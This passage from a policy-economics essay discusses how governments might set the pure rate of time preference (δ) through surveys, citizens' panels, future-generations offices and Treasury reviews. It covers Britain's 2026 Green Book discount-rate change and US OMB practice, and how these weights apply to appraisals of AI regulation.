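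A survey could ask the public about δ more directly, using the same choice that would suit an expert panel, between healthy years now and healthy years in 2126. Law and colleagues' results suggest that the organisers would have to make respondents choose one or the other, and test several wordings. Otherwise a government could get almost any δ it wanted by choosing the question.

### Letting a citizens' panel choose

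A mini-public is a randomly selected group of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and give a recommendation. Its members have more time than survey respondents do. In *The Choice of the Social Discount Rate*, Ogami proposes that such a group choose the discount rate for climate policy. Ogami contrasts a "prescriptive" approach, which starts from fairness between generations and usually gives a rate of about 1%, with a "descriptive" approach, which follows market returns and usually gives about 5%. A £100 benefit a century from now is worth £37 today at 1% and 76p at 5%.

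Ogami argues that supporters of both the prescriptive and descriptive approaches should accept a mini-public. Its members can consider fairness between generations, as the prescriptive side wants. They are also a sample of the people alive today, whose preferences the descriptive side wants the rate to reflect.

The second half of the argument is weaker. After several weekends of hearing evidence, the panel's members no longer think like the public they came from. An economist who wants to follow people's actual preferences could object that the panel reports what citizens would think if they knew more, rather than what they think now. Ogami's supporters can answer that a market return doesn't measure people's views about later generations either. That seems right, but it means economists who take the descriptive approach would have to change their view of which preferences matter.

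A mini-public would also do better to choose δ than the whole discount rate, which includes a forecast of growth. Randomly chosen citizens have no advantage in forecasting.

Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, explains why mini-publics, which are panels of randomly selected citizens, might take the long term seriously. Organisers use quotas for characteristics such as age, education and ethnicity so that the panel resembles the population. Random selection makes it hard for a company or lobby to place its own people on the panel. Facilitators keep confident speakers from dominating, and members question experts and advocates from different sides. In such a discussion, people have a weak case if their only argument for a policy is that later people will bear the burden. Smith cites encouraging experience with citizens' juries on climate and planning,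 but says researchers still need to study more systematically how far ahead mini-publics look.

The experiment with the broken bottle suggests that a few minutes of reading can change people's answers. If so, whoever writes the briefing for a mini-public has a good deal of influence over δ. A panel that hears only Ramsey's side will probably choose a lower value than one that also hears the case for favouring one's own generation. Organisers could let advocates of each view write their own part of the briefing. They could also run two panels with different organisers and use the gap between the results to measure how much the procedure matters.

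Governments have to decide beforehand what they will do with the answer. Smith reports that some Polish mayors promise to carry out any recommendation with more than 80% support in a citizens' assembly, and decide for themselves whether to carry out those with between 50% and 80%. A finance ministry could adopt the same rule if assembly members voted on which values of δ they could accept. NICE, the body that assesses medical treatments for Britain's health service, had a Citizens Council to advise on its priorities. According to Smith, the council had rather limited influence and too little time and money for detailed analysis.

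### Speaking for people who are not yet born

A mini-public still contains only living people. Researchers in Japan have tried to correct for this with "future design", in which some participants speak for later generations or everyone takes a later generation's point of view. Takeda, Hizen and Saijo, for example, organised a citizens' debate about public facilities in which some participants represented "imaginary future generations".

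Koirala, Timilsina and Kotani (2021), in *Deliberative forms of democracy and intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, tested a related idea with real money. They put 312 students into groups of three, called generations, and arranged most of the groups in sequences of six. The first group chose between 3,600 points for itself (option A) and 2,700 points (option B). Each later group faced the same choice, but every time a group chose A, both options were worth 900 points less for all the groups after it. A sequence would earn 16,200 points in total if all six groups chose B, but only 8,100 if they all chose A, and the last group would then lose points.

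If the first group takes the extra 900 points, the five groups after it lose 4,500 in total. If the first group weighs all five equally, taking them makes sense only if it values each point they lose at less than a fifth of a point it gains.

Koirala and colleagues compared three procedures:

| Procedure | Groups that chose B |
|---|---|
| Secret majority vote without discussion | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Up to ten minutes of discussion, then a vote | 4 of 33 (12%) |
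| Discussion, with written reasons and advice for later groups, then a vote | 10 of 36 (28%) |

In the third procedure, later groups also read what earlier groups had written. Some groups that chose B wrote that they should not harm others. Groups that chose A typically wrote that A gave them more points.

Koirala and colleagues conclude that discussion makes groups more likely to choose B, and that having to give written reasons as well makes them more likely still. The evidence for discussion alone is thin, because it rests on two extra groups choosing B, and a simple comparison of the proportions found no significant difference. The evidence for discussion with written reasons is more convincing, since the same test found a clear difference from voting alone, though 26 of the 36 groups still took the money. Each additional group member who had shown concern for others in a separate game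 also raised the chance of choosing B by about 11 percentage points, nearly as much as the 14 points that Koirala and colleagues attribute to discussion with written reasons.

The results apply to δ only in a general way, because the later groups were fellow students at the same university and nobody had to imagine the twenty-second century. But the procedure is easy to copy. A parliament or mini-public that chose δ could write a public explanation addressed to the people of 2126, and the next panel could begin by reading it.

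No participant in this experiment played a future person. Koirala and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Kamijo and others, in which more groups chose the sustainable option when one member of each group was given the task of representing later generations. If a group were setting δ, a member assigned to defend the people of 2126 would presumably ask for zero, whatever she thought was fair. The result would then depend on the number of such seats, so whoever allocated them would in effect have already chosen a weight. Allocating seats in proportion to population would not help, because Barrett and Schmidt cite a cautious estimate of about 10,000 future people for every person alive today, which would leave the living with about one seat in ten thousand. Asking every member to take both points of view before voting avoids this problem.

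### Offices for future generations

Some countries have instead appointed an official to defend later generations. Smith compares three such offices:

| Country | Period | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2001–2006 | Obtain information from government, examine bills, and ask parliamentary committees for time to prepare an opinion |
| Hungary | 2008–2011 | Investigate complaints, take laws to the higher courts and suspend administrative actions, mainly to protect the environment |
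| Wales | From 2016 | Advise and review public bodies, and report on their progress a year before each election |

The Israeli commissioner's strongest power was the right to ask for time, which could delay a law. He rarely used it openly, but members of parliament still complained about the office's cost and its interference in their work, and they did not replace him when his term ended. In Hungary, a new constitution turned the office into a deputy post with a tiny staff, and the deputy could not investigate anything without a superior's consent. The Welsh commissioner was still at work when Smith wrote, but had no comparable powers over parliament.

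Smith draws three challenges to legitimacy from this history. Critics ask what right an unelected official has to obstruct an elected parliament. The offices are also politically weak, because the people they protect can't vote, donate or protest. And one person has to judge what future people want, although those people will disagree. Some religious politicians in Israel thought the commissioner's idea of the future was too secular. He replied that he wanted to leave later generations as many choices as possible, but Smith points out that people also disagree about which choices matter.

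Smith has a good answer to the first challenge. Parliaments create these offices because they know they tend to favor the short term, and they can also abolish them. But this makes the second challenge worse, since a government that finds the office annoying can remove it without losing much political support.

For the other two, Smith recommends that the offices regularly use mini-publics. A random group of citizens would bring more points of view than a single commissioner, and public involvement might give the office some defenders. The first benefit is plausible, but the second is doubtful in a case like Hungary's. The commissioner there received more than 200 substantial complaints a year from the public, yet the government downgraded the office while removing many other checks on its power.

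An office like this seems better suited to checking how other people use δ than to setting it. It could, for example, object when a department leaves distant harms out of an appraisal. A government could also ask the office to set δ, much as many governments ask a central bank to set interest rates. But a central bank usually has an inflation target that parliament can judge it against. Nobody could check the office's δ in that way, and its opponents would soon ask why one official's view of fairness should bind everyone else.

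*Beyond Short-Termism*, a forum post (Beyond Singularity, 2025), suggests that AI systems follow two adjustable settings, one for how much the future counts and one for whose welfare counts. An assembly of experts would set a range for each once or twice a year, continuous public feedback would adjust the values, and constitutional rules would limit both. The post calls the first setting δ and uses it as a discount *factor*, so a higher number gives the future more weight. One example sets it at 1.02. If this applies yearly, a person living a century from now counts about seven times as much as a person today, and someone living in 500 years about 20,000 times as much. This weighting is meant to compensate for human short-sightedness, but because it grows every year, it soon goes far beyond equal treatment. A sensible constitutional limit might be that nobody counts for more than a present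 person because of their date of birth.

### Doing without the weight

All these procedures try to find a weight that citizens can accept. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that for the worst dangers governments can mostly do without such a weight. They criticize a common longtermist argument that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Governments that acted on this argument would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might raise taxes, cut pensions, medical care and the arts, build self-sufficient underground colonies, and pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous technologies. Shulman and Thornley think a government that tried this would lose most citizens' support. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic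 government could not adopt and sustain it.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending than governments now do. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world's population is below 9 billion, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

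Shulman and Thornley then describe a package of measures that includes better protective equipment and vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. They use a value of a statistical life of $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discount the benefit by 7% a year as if it all arrived at the end of the decade:

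0.055% × 330 million people × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes even if later generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If the value of life is also set at $11.8 million and the discount rate at 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

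The weakest number is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, but they have no measurement to support this. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. If it did so in only one in 10,000, the benefit would be $65 billion, less than the package would cost.

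The case for the AI measures alone is stronger because they are cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a small part of the total. By the same arithmetic, that spending would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe within the decade by about 1 in 65,000. This applies to research and oversight, but a rule that delayed useful AI products would have other costs that the $10 billion doesn't include.

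Longtermists may still want governments to spend more, but Shulman and Thornley argue that the extra spending would achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the remaining ones overlap with them. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Making laboratories safer halves the first chance and cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection halves the second chance, which would also cut the total by 0.5 points on its own, but once laboratories are safer it cuts only another 0.25.

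Ordinary analysis may not always support policies that require so little of the public. In Jones's model, it justifies spending about 16% of GDP a year on AI safety even when future generations are given no weight, and voters might reject that too. Shulman and Thornley's policy is moderate because they think the best measures are cheap.

Their approach leaves out measures that do little for the living, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. For these, they would count people's "altruistic willingness to pay", which is what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. There is an American precedent: the Department of Justice has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion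 a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to raise that figure by persuading people.

This lets citizens express a weight on future generations in dollars without seeing a δ. But the $5 is an assumption, and a survey of the true figure would probably find that it depends on the wording, as other answers about the future do. The figure would also matter a lot in some AI appraisals. If a biased AI system in the courts would do most of its damage after 2076, most of the benefit of preventing that damage goes to people who aren't yet born. The case for prevention then depends largely on what present citizens would pay on their behalf, unless the analysis counts those people directly, which brings back δ.

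### The longtermist reply

Barrett and Schmidt set out an argument for going further and letting the value of the outcome largely determine which institutions and policies we choose, even if voters would prefer others. The argument is that stakes outweigh other considerations when they are high enough, as when a government overrides normal rights in a war or natural disaster. Decisions that affect the long-term future have enormous stakes, because trillions of lives may depend on them. They cite the philosopher John Halstead, who argues that nearly every major theory of democracy accepts that very high stakes can outweigh the value of democratic procedure.

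The argument for overriding voters because the stakes are so high assumes an answer to the question a vote on the weight would be meant to settle. The stakes are that high only if lives that may never begin count heavily, and people who hold a person-affecting view deny that they do. An official who overrode voters on this ground would impose a disputed answer in population ethics.

Barrett and Schmidt also doubt that high stakes can make a government legitimate. Many theorists accept that a government loses its right to rule by acting very badly, but few think it gains that right by doing enough good. A government that treated the whole long-term future as an emergency would have a permanent excuse to ignore its citizens. Longtermists have a further reason to fear such a government, because with advanced AI it might keep itself in power for a very long time and make its mistakes permanent.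 Democracies also tended to score higher in the one systematic attempt Barrett and Schmidt know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals.

Shulman and Thornley go further and ask longtermists to commit publicly to the democratic limit. Longtermists may try to persuade voters to care more about the future, but should not press governments to spend more than ordinary analysis and citizens' altruism justify. This is partly out of respect for other people's preferences and partly strategic, since voters who suspect that longtermists would impose heavy burdens once in power may refuse to work with them. A longtermist can make this commitment and still believe that δ should be zero, because it covers only what governments should do while most citizens disagree with her, not whether those citizens are right.

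## How an elicited weight should enter an appraisal

Whoever chooses δ, officials still have to decide where to put it in the analysis, and that decision matters most when the people they asked disagree about its value.

Suppose a rule on AI costs one unit of welfare now and gives two units to people living 100 years from now, who are as well off as we are and certain to exist. The benefit is worth 2/(1 + δ)^100 today, so the rule passes if δ is below 2^(1/100) − 1, or about 0.7%. It passes at the economists' median of 0.5% and fails at their mean of 1.1%.

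An official could report this to a minister in four ways. The probabilities in the table come from the imaginary panel in which 65 of 100 experts set δ at zero and the other 35 at 3.15%.

| Use of the weight | What the minister reads |
|---|---|
| One official value (0.5%) | The benefit is worth 1.21 times the cost, so the rule passes |
| A probability distribution | The benefit is worth 1.33 times the cost on average, and there is a 65% chance that the rule passes |
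| Several values | The benefit is worth 2 times the cost at δ = 0, 1.21 at 0.5% and 0.67 at 1.1% |
| A break-even value | The rule passes if δ is below 0.7% |

If the government has one official value, someone made the moral choice before anyone proposed the rule. If the model uses probabilities, the choice depends on who sat on the panel. The other two methods leave the choice to the minister.

### The trouble with a probability for δ

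The 65% is the share of the panel that would approve the rule, not the probability that something will happen.

M. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion objected to this use of probability in *Uncertainty*, their 1990 guide to policy analysis. Some quantities, such as the failure rate of a machine, have a true value that analysts don't know, and a probability distribution expresses that ignorance well. Others, such as the discount rate, are what they called "value parameters", which express the preferences of the decision-maker or the people she represents. Morgan and Henrion thought analysts should vary these openly and show how the result changes. A disagreement about values can affect the result more than any disagreement about facts, and an average hides it. People may also work out what they value by seeing what follows from different answers.

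Suppose the AI rule has a 50% chance of working and yields four units of welfare if it does. If a simulation draws both the outcome and δ at random, the rule will be worthwhile in about a third of the runs. A reader can't tell whether the failures come from doubt about whether the rule works or from disagreement about ethics. The difference matters because engineers could test whether the rule works, but no test will reveal δ. An official who reported the results separately for each δ would show that the rule has a 50% chance of being worthwhile at δ = 0 and no chance at δ = 3.15%, where even a rule that works is worth only 0.18 units.

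Jones did much the same in his simulations of AI safety spending, where he reported the results with and without future generations separately.

MacAskill and colleagues, who do assign probabilities to moral theories, would reply that a minister can be unsure what is right. If she is 65% confident that all generations count equally, she has some reason to choose a weight between those the two views imply. That seems correct, but the confidence that matters is hers. An analyst who feeds the panel's split into the model replaces her confidence in each view with the share of panellists who hold it. If the analyst shows her the result under each view, she can weigh the views herself.

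### One rate for the whole government

Showing several results also has a drawback, because departments may act on different ones. Suppose a technology department uses δ = 0 and approves a policy that gives up one unit of welfare now for 1.2 units in 100 years. A health department uses 0.5% and rejects a policy that gives up one unit now for 1.6 units in 100 years, because at that rate the 1.6 units are worth only 0.97 today. If the government had chosen the second policy instead of the first, people in 100 years would have gained a third more for the same sacrifice. This is a strong argument for a common rate because it holds whatever the right δ is.

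A fixed rate also makes it harder for officials to choose the number that suits the result they want. The choice of rate matters a great deal for a British treaty on the Chagos Islands, under which the government pays Mauritius over 99 years. Within days of the Treasury announcing its new discount rate in September 2026, an opposition MP asked how the change affected the total cost of the deal. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were still £101 million a year in today's money. Only the rate for calculating their present value had changed, and the new rate applied to all long-term government investments of this kind.

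If the payments were a level £101 million a year, they would be worth roughly £2.8 billion today at a constant discount rate of 3.5% and £3.2 billion at 3%. A government that could pick a rate for each treaty could easily make this one look £400 million cheaper by choosing the higher rate.

The drawback of this protection is that if the official value is wrong, every long-term policy is misjudged in the same direction, and the error can last for decades. Until 2026, the British rate was based on the assumption that consumption per person would grow by 2% a year. According to Freeman and Groom, that figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and growth has since been slower.

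### The British review of 2026

That outdated forecast was one reason for changing the rate. The Treasury appointed Freeman, of the University of York, and Groom, of the University of Exeter, in December 2025, and they delivered their report on 30 June 2026. Both had worked on the surveys of economists and philosophers. According to HM Treasury's terms of reference, they had also written its previous report on discounting, in 2018, with Michael Spackman. Times Higher Education's *Wider societal impact ‘is the reason we became academics’* (2026) reports that they saw the adoption of a key recommendation as the product of more than 20 years' work.

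Over six months they read the academic literature, compared other countries' guidelines, ran their open survey, and questioned panels of academic experts and groups of officials who use the Green Book. They also refitted their models to British consumption data going back to 1830.

Freeman and Groom first had to decide whether to include δ in the discount rate at all. A government that instead uses the "social opportunity cost", the return the money would have earned in private hands, never needs to state a δ. Britain did this until 2003. They kept the welfare-based approach, which most of their survey respondents preferred. So did the research centre CETEx, in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*.

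Their recommendations for the first thirty years of a project were:

| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Rate before the addition for risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded up to 2% |
| Addition for risk (L) | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

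The old catastrophe component raised the rate because it allowed for disasters that wipe out a project's benefits. Freeman and Groom's new adjustment covers only disasters that people survive. It lowers the rate because a reservoir is worth more to people whom a disaster has left much poorer than it would have been to rich people. They kept L at 1%, but it is now purely a premium for the tendency of public projects to pay off most when the economy is doing well. The old L had also included an unspecified amount of existential risk.

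This is an improvement for AI policy. An official can no longer assume that the general discount rate already covers the risk of extinction, so the appraisal of a rule that reduces this risk has to count the reduction as a benefit. But Freeman and Groom did not say how to value it.

They gave only brief reasons for leaving δ at 0.5%. They thought that either zero or 0.5% was plausible, found few good estimates of what people prefer, and relied on "the best available evidence" and expert opinion. It is also hard to tell how much their choice of δ affected the rate they recommended. The formula gave 1.875%, which they compared with the survey answers, foreign guidelines and the yield on inflation-protected British government bonds. The bonds yielded slightly over 2%, so they settled on 2%. If δ had been zero, the formula would have given 1.375%, and they might have recommended a lower rate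 or decided that the bond market was a better guide.

Some of the evidence behind the 2% was also less independent than it looks, because the people who wrote the recommendation had helped run the surveys and write the previous report. This overlap doesn't suggest a mistake, since few people know the field as well as they do, but agreement between these sources is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ones. The bond yields are the main evidence without this overlap.

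### A ban on testing other values

Freeman and Groom also recommended that officials stop repeating their calculations at other discount rates, which would end the Treasury's old test at δ = 0 for very long projects. They argue that a present value should express "HM Treasury's single best view of what constitutes social welfare", so there should be only one. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits and costs in each period, so that people could discuss fairness separately.

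The old test deserved criticism because it compared 0.5% with zero and never with anything higher, so it could only make long-term policies look better. No appraisal would have included the view of an economist who favours 1.1%.

An undiscounted profile is harder to use, though. For the AI rule at the start of this section, it would show a loss of one in 2026 and a gain of two in 2126, and a minister would still have to decide whether the gain is worth the loss. If she simply adds up the figures, she has set δ at zero without noticing. If the figures are in pounds, she has also ignored the wealth effect. Officials could make the profile more useful by printing the break-even δ beside it.

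The two recommendations are compatible. Officials could use 0.5% for the headline result, to keep departments consistent, and report separately how far δ would have to change to reverse that result. This fits the Treasury's own guidance. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) says that since February 2026 the manual has told decision-makers not to rely on a single summary figure. A proposal can be good value even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs, because some benefits have no price.

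### How the Treasury responded

The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in early September, before it published its full response. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury presented the change as part of a plan to boost investment and give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". The Green Book changed on 28 October, the day of the Budget. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They also committed to reviewing the rate every five years.

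The university described the new rate as giving greater weight to the future impact of today's decisions. The lower rate does this, but none of the change came from δ. Freeman and Groom recommended a lower rate because they expect slower growth and worry about economic disasters. They also raised the elasticity, which on its own would have increased the rate. On their figures, the government cares as much about the welfare of people in 2126 as it did before. People who hear "more weight on the future" could easily think the government had decided to care more about later generations.

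### What the new approach would do to an AI rule

The review does not discuss AI, but it recommends that public bodies not have their own discount rates, except where projects differ in length or in the kind of risk they carry. That would rule out asking AI experts for a δ and using it only for AI. A panel could still advise the Treasury on the δ for the whole government.

Freeman and Groom's exception for risk matters more than one would expect. They propose a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which bring their largest benefits when society is in severe decline. Their examples are preparation for pandemics and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Some AI safety measures seem to fit the description, such as a reserve system that keeps hospitals running if the AI systems they depend on fail everywhere at once. The department would have to persuade the Treasury. On both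 schedules the rate falls after 30 years and again after 75, which gives these values for £100 of benefit a century from now:

| Schedule | Value today |
|---|---|
| Old standard schedule | £5 |
| Recommended standard schedule | £8 |
| Recommended standard schedule, with δ cut to zero | £13 |
| Recommended social insurance schedule | £34 |

Classifying an AI measure as insurance would multiply its distant benefits by more than four, whereas switching from the economists' median δ to strict equality between generations would multiply them by only 1.6. So someone who wants AI safety to do well in British appraisals would gain more by winning the argument about insurance than the one about δ.

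The weight on future people also depends on how an appraisal values lives saved. Officials used to discount health and lives at a separate, lower rate. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert them into money in each future year and then apply the ordinary rate. Since people pay more for health as they get richer, the value of a life has to rise over time, and they suggest about 2% a year as a possible default until someone measures it properly. If the value rose by 2% a year for a century, a life saved in 2126 would count for 56% of a life saved today on the standard schedule. At 1.5% a year, it would count for 34%. This growth rate affects the weight on people in 2126 about as much as the whole of δ does.

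The discount rates also stop at 125 years, the limit the Treasury has set on its calculations since 2018. For longer projects, Freeman and Groom recommend "explicit welfare analysis", in which officials would model changes in people's welfare instead of discounting sums of money. On the total view, with no other hazards, 54% of the value of preventing extinction lies beyond year 125 at a δ of 0.5%, and 91% at the philosophers' 0.075%. So the review gives no rate for most of the benefit of the policies where future generations matter most. A welfare analysis still needs a δ, and it also requires officials to decide whether to count people who may never exist, which they could avoid when they used a discount rate.

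Freeman and Groom make the same recommendation for "transformational" projects, partly because these may change the economy's growth rate. The IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, raised a similar doubt in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* about whether tools designed for small decisions are good enough for projects meant to bring fundamental change. Rules on advanced AI are an obvious candidate for the "transformational" label. If AI raised growth in consumption per person to 2.5% a year, the review's formula would give a discount rate of 3.125% instead of 1.875%, and that higher rate would apply to every reservoir and railway in the country. The five-yearly reviews should eventually catch such a change, and Freeman and Groom also advise an earlier review if growth forecasts shift substantially.

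### How the United States sets its rates

American officials have usually shown more than one result. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees regulation for the White House, told agencies in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, to calculate a rule's effects at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflected the return on government bonds, and the higher one the average return on private capital. For a rule with important effects on later generations, agencies could also use a lower positive rate.

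Over long periods, discount rates of 3% and 7% hardly ever lead to the same conclusion. If an AI rule costs $5 today and prevents $100 of damage in a century, the benefit is worth $5.20 today at 3% and 12 cents at 7%, so the rule barely passes at 3% and clearly fails at 7%. An appraisal that shows several values without explaining what someone would have to think to prefer each one gives officials no guidance on which result to believe.

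In November 2023 OMB replaced the pair with a single rate of 2%, with lower rates for effects more than thirty years away. The same $100 would be worth about $14 or more. In January 2025 an executive order from President Trump told OMB to withdraw the revision and bring back the 2003 text. The official value of a benefit in 2126 therefore rose and fell within fifteen months, although nobody had learned anything new about what we owe to later people. Setting an official value protects it from manipulation by departments, but a new government can still change it.

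None of these American rates contains a separate δ, because officials took them from markets. An elicited δ would therefore have no obvious place in an appraisal that uses them. It would most likely fit in the extra calculation for later generations, which could use a δ of zero provided that the wealth effect kept the total rate positive.

EPA (2024) distinguishes "intragenerational" discounting, for effects within the lifetimes of people now alive, from "intergenerational" discounting, for effects over much longer periods. AI policies can be divided the same way. A rule against AI-assisted fraud would fall under the first, and a rule about irreversible control of infrastructure under the second. For government purchases and leases, OMB (2026) publishes new rates under a different circular, A-94. The 2026 rates, not adjusted for inflation, run from 3.4% over three years to 4.1% over thirty.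 They are forecasts of market interest rates, which can help an agency decide whether to lease or buy computers but not how much weight to give the welfare of future generations.

### Break-even values in practice

A break-even value lets people who disagree about δ use the same appraisal. If the rule against locking a biased AI system into the courts costs as much as 50 years of the harm it would prevent, its break-even δ is 0.71%. A philosopher who favours zero and an economist who favours 0.5% can then both approve the rule without settling which of them is right. If it costs as much as 75 years of harm, the break-even falls to 0.29%. The philosopher would still approve the rule but the economist would not, so they would have to debate the value of δ.

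A 50% error in the estimated cost moves the break-even value from one side of the economists' median to the other, so officials in this position might do better to study the cost of the rule than to commission another survey of δ. If the facts behind the break-even value are uncertain, they should report it as a range.

Some policies have more than one break-even value. Suppose a government builds an AI system into its power grid. Installing it lowers welfare by one unit. The system then raises welfare by four units in 2076 and lowers it by 3.6 units in 2126, when engineers no longer know how to run the grid without it. The project fails at δ = 0 because the losses total 4.6 units, more than the gain of four. It also fails at high rates, because the gain in 2076 is discounted too heavily. It passes only if δ is between about 0.63% and 1.95%. The economists' mean is in that range, but their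 median is not. An official who reported only one of the two thresholds would mislead the minister, so it is safest to plot the result over the whole range of δ.

The main objection to break-even values is that they give the moral choice back to the people a fixed rate was meant to restrain. A minister can find 0.7% acceptable for a policy she likes and too low for one she doesn't. Publishing the values makes this easier to catch. Approving a policy with a break-even of 0.3% makes sense only if δ is below 0.3%. If the same government rejects a policy with a break-even of 1% solely because the benefits come too late, it is being inconsistent, because that requires a δ above 1%. Britain has begun to publish the business cases for its major projects, so if they included break-even values, researchers or a parliamentary committee could run this check on many decisions at once.

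For measures against extinction, a break-even δ is not enough, because the result also depends on how much it matters that future people come to exist at all. Suppose a measure costs everyone 1% of a year's welfare and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. It passes if the future is worth at least 100 years of present welfare. The people now alive have perhaps 40 years left on average, so on their own they don't justify it. Let a life that may never begin count for some share of a present life, from 0 on a strict person-affecting view to 1 on a total view. With no other hazards, and counting the 40 years in full for simplicity, the measure passes in these cases:

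| δ | Weight on lives that may never begin |
|---|---|
| 0.075% | About 0.05 or more |
| 0.5% | About 0.4 or more |
| 1.1% | None is high enough |

Someone with the philosophers' low δ needs only a slight belief that it is good for future people to exist, while someone at the economists' median needs to be nearly halfway to the total view. A survey with separate questions about δ and the value of future people's existence would show a minister how many respondents fall on each side, which a panel's average δ could not show.

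### Appraisals of AI laws, and appraisals written with AI

An appraisal can apply a weight on the future only if it puts numbers on future benefits. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated what companies would pay to comply but described most of the benefits in words, so no choice of δ could change their value. It isn't clear whether any government has stated a δ in appraising an AI law, or counted human extinction among the harms. An appraisal of a British AI bill would normally use the Treasury's δ from the Green Book, even if nobody who drafted the bill had thought about later generations.

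Officials may also use AI models to draft appraisals, and a draft can contain a weight that nobody chose. If the official doesn't specify a discount rate, the model may supply one from its training data or leave out effects after 2050. Training can influence a model's values in ways that are hard to notice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants built from models trained on short stories about people took on some of the characters' preferences and, in one experiment, their moral beliefs. This doesn't show that any current model favours a high or low δ. Officials can guard against such a bias by giving the model the official δ and the time horizon at the start, then checking the calculation themselves. They can also have a different model draft the list of effects and check whether it includes the same distant harms.
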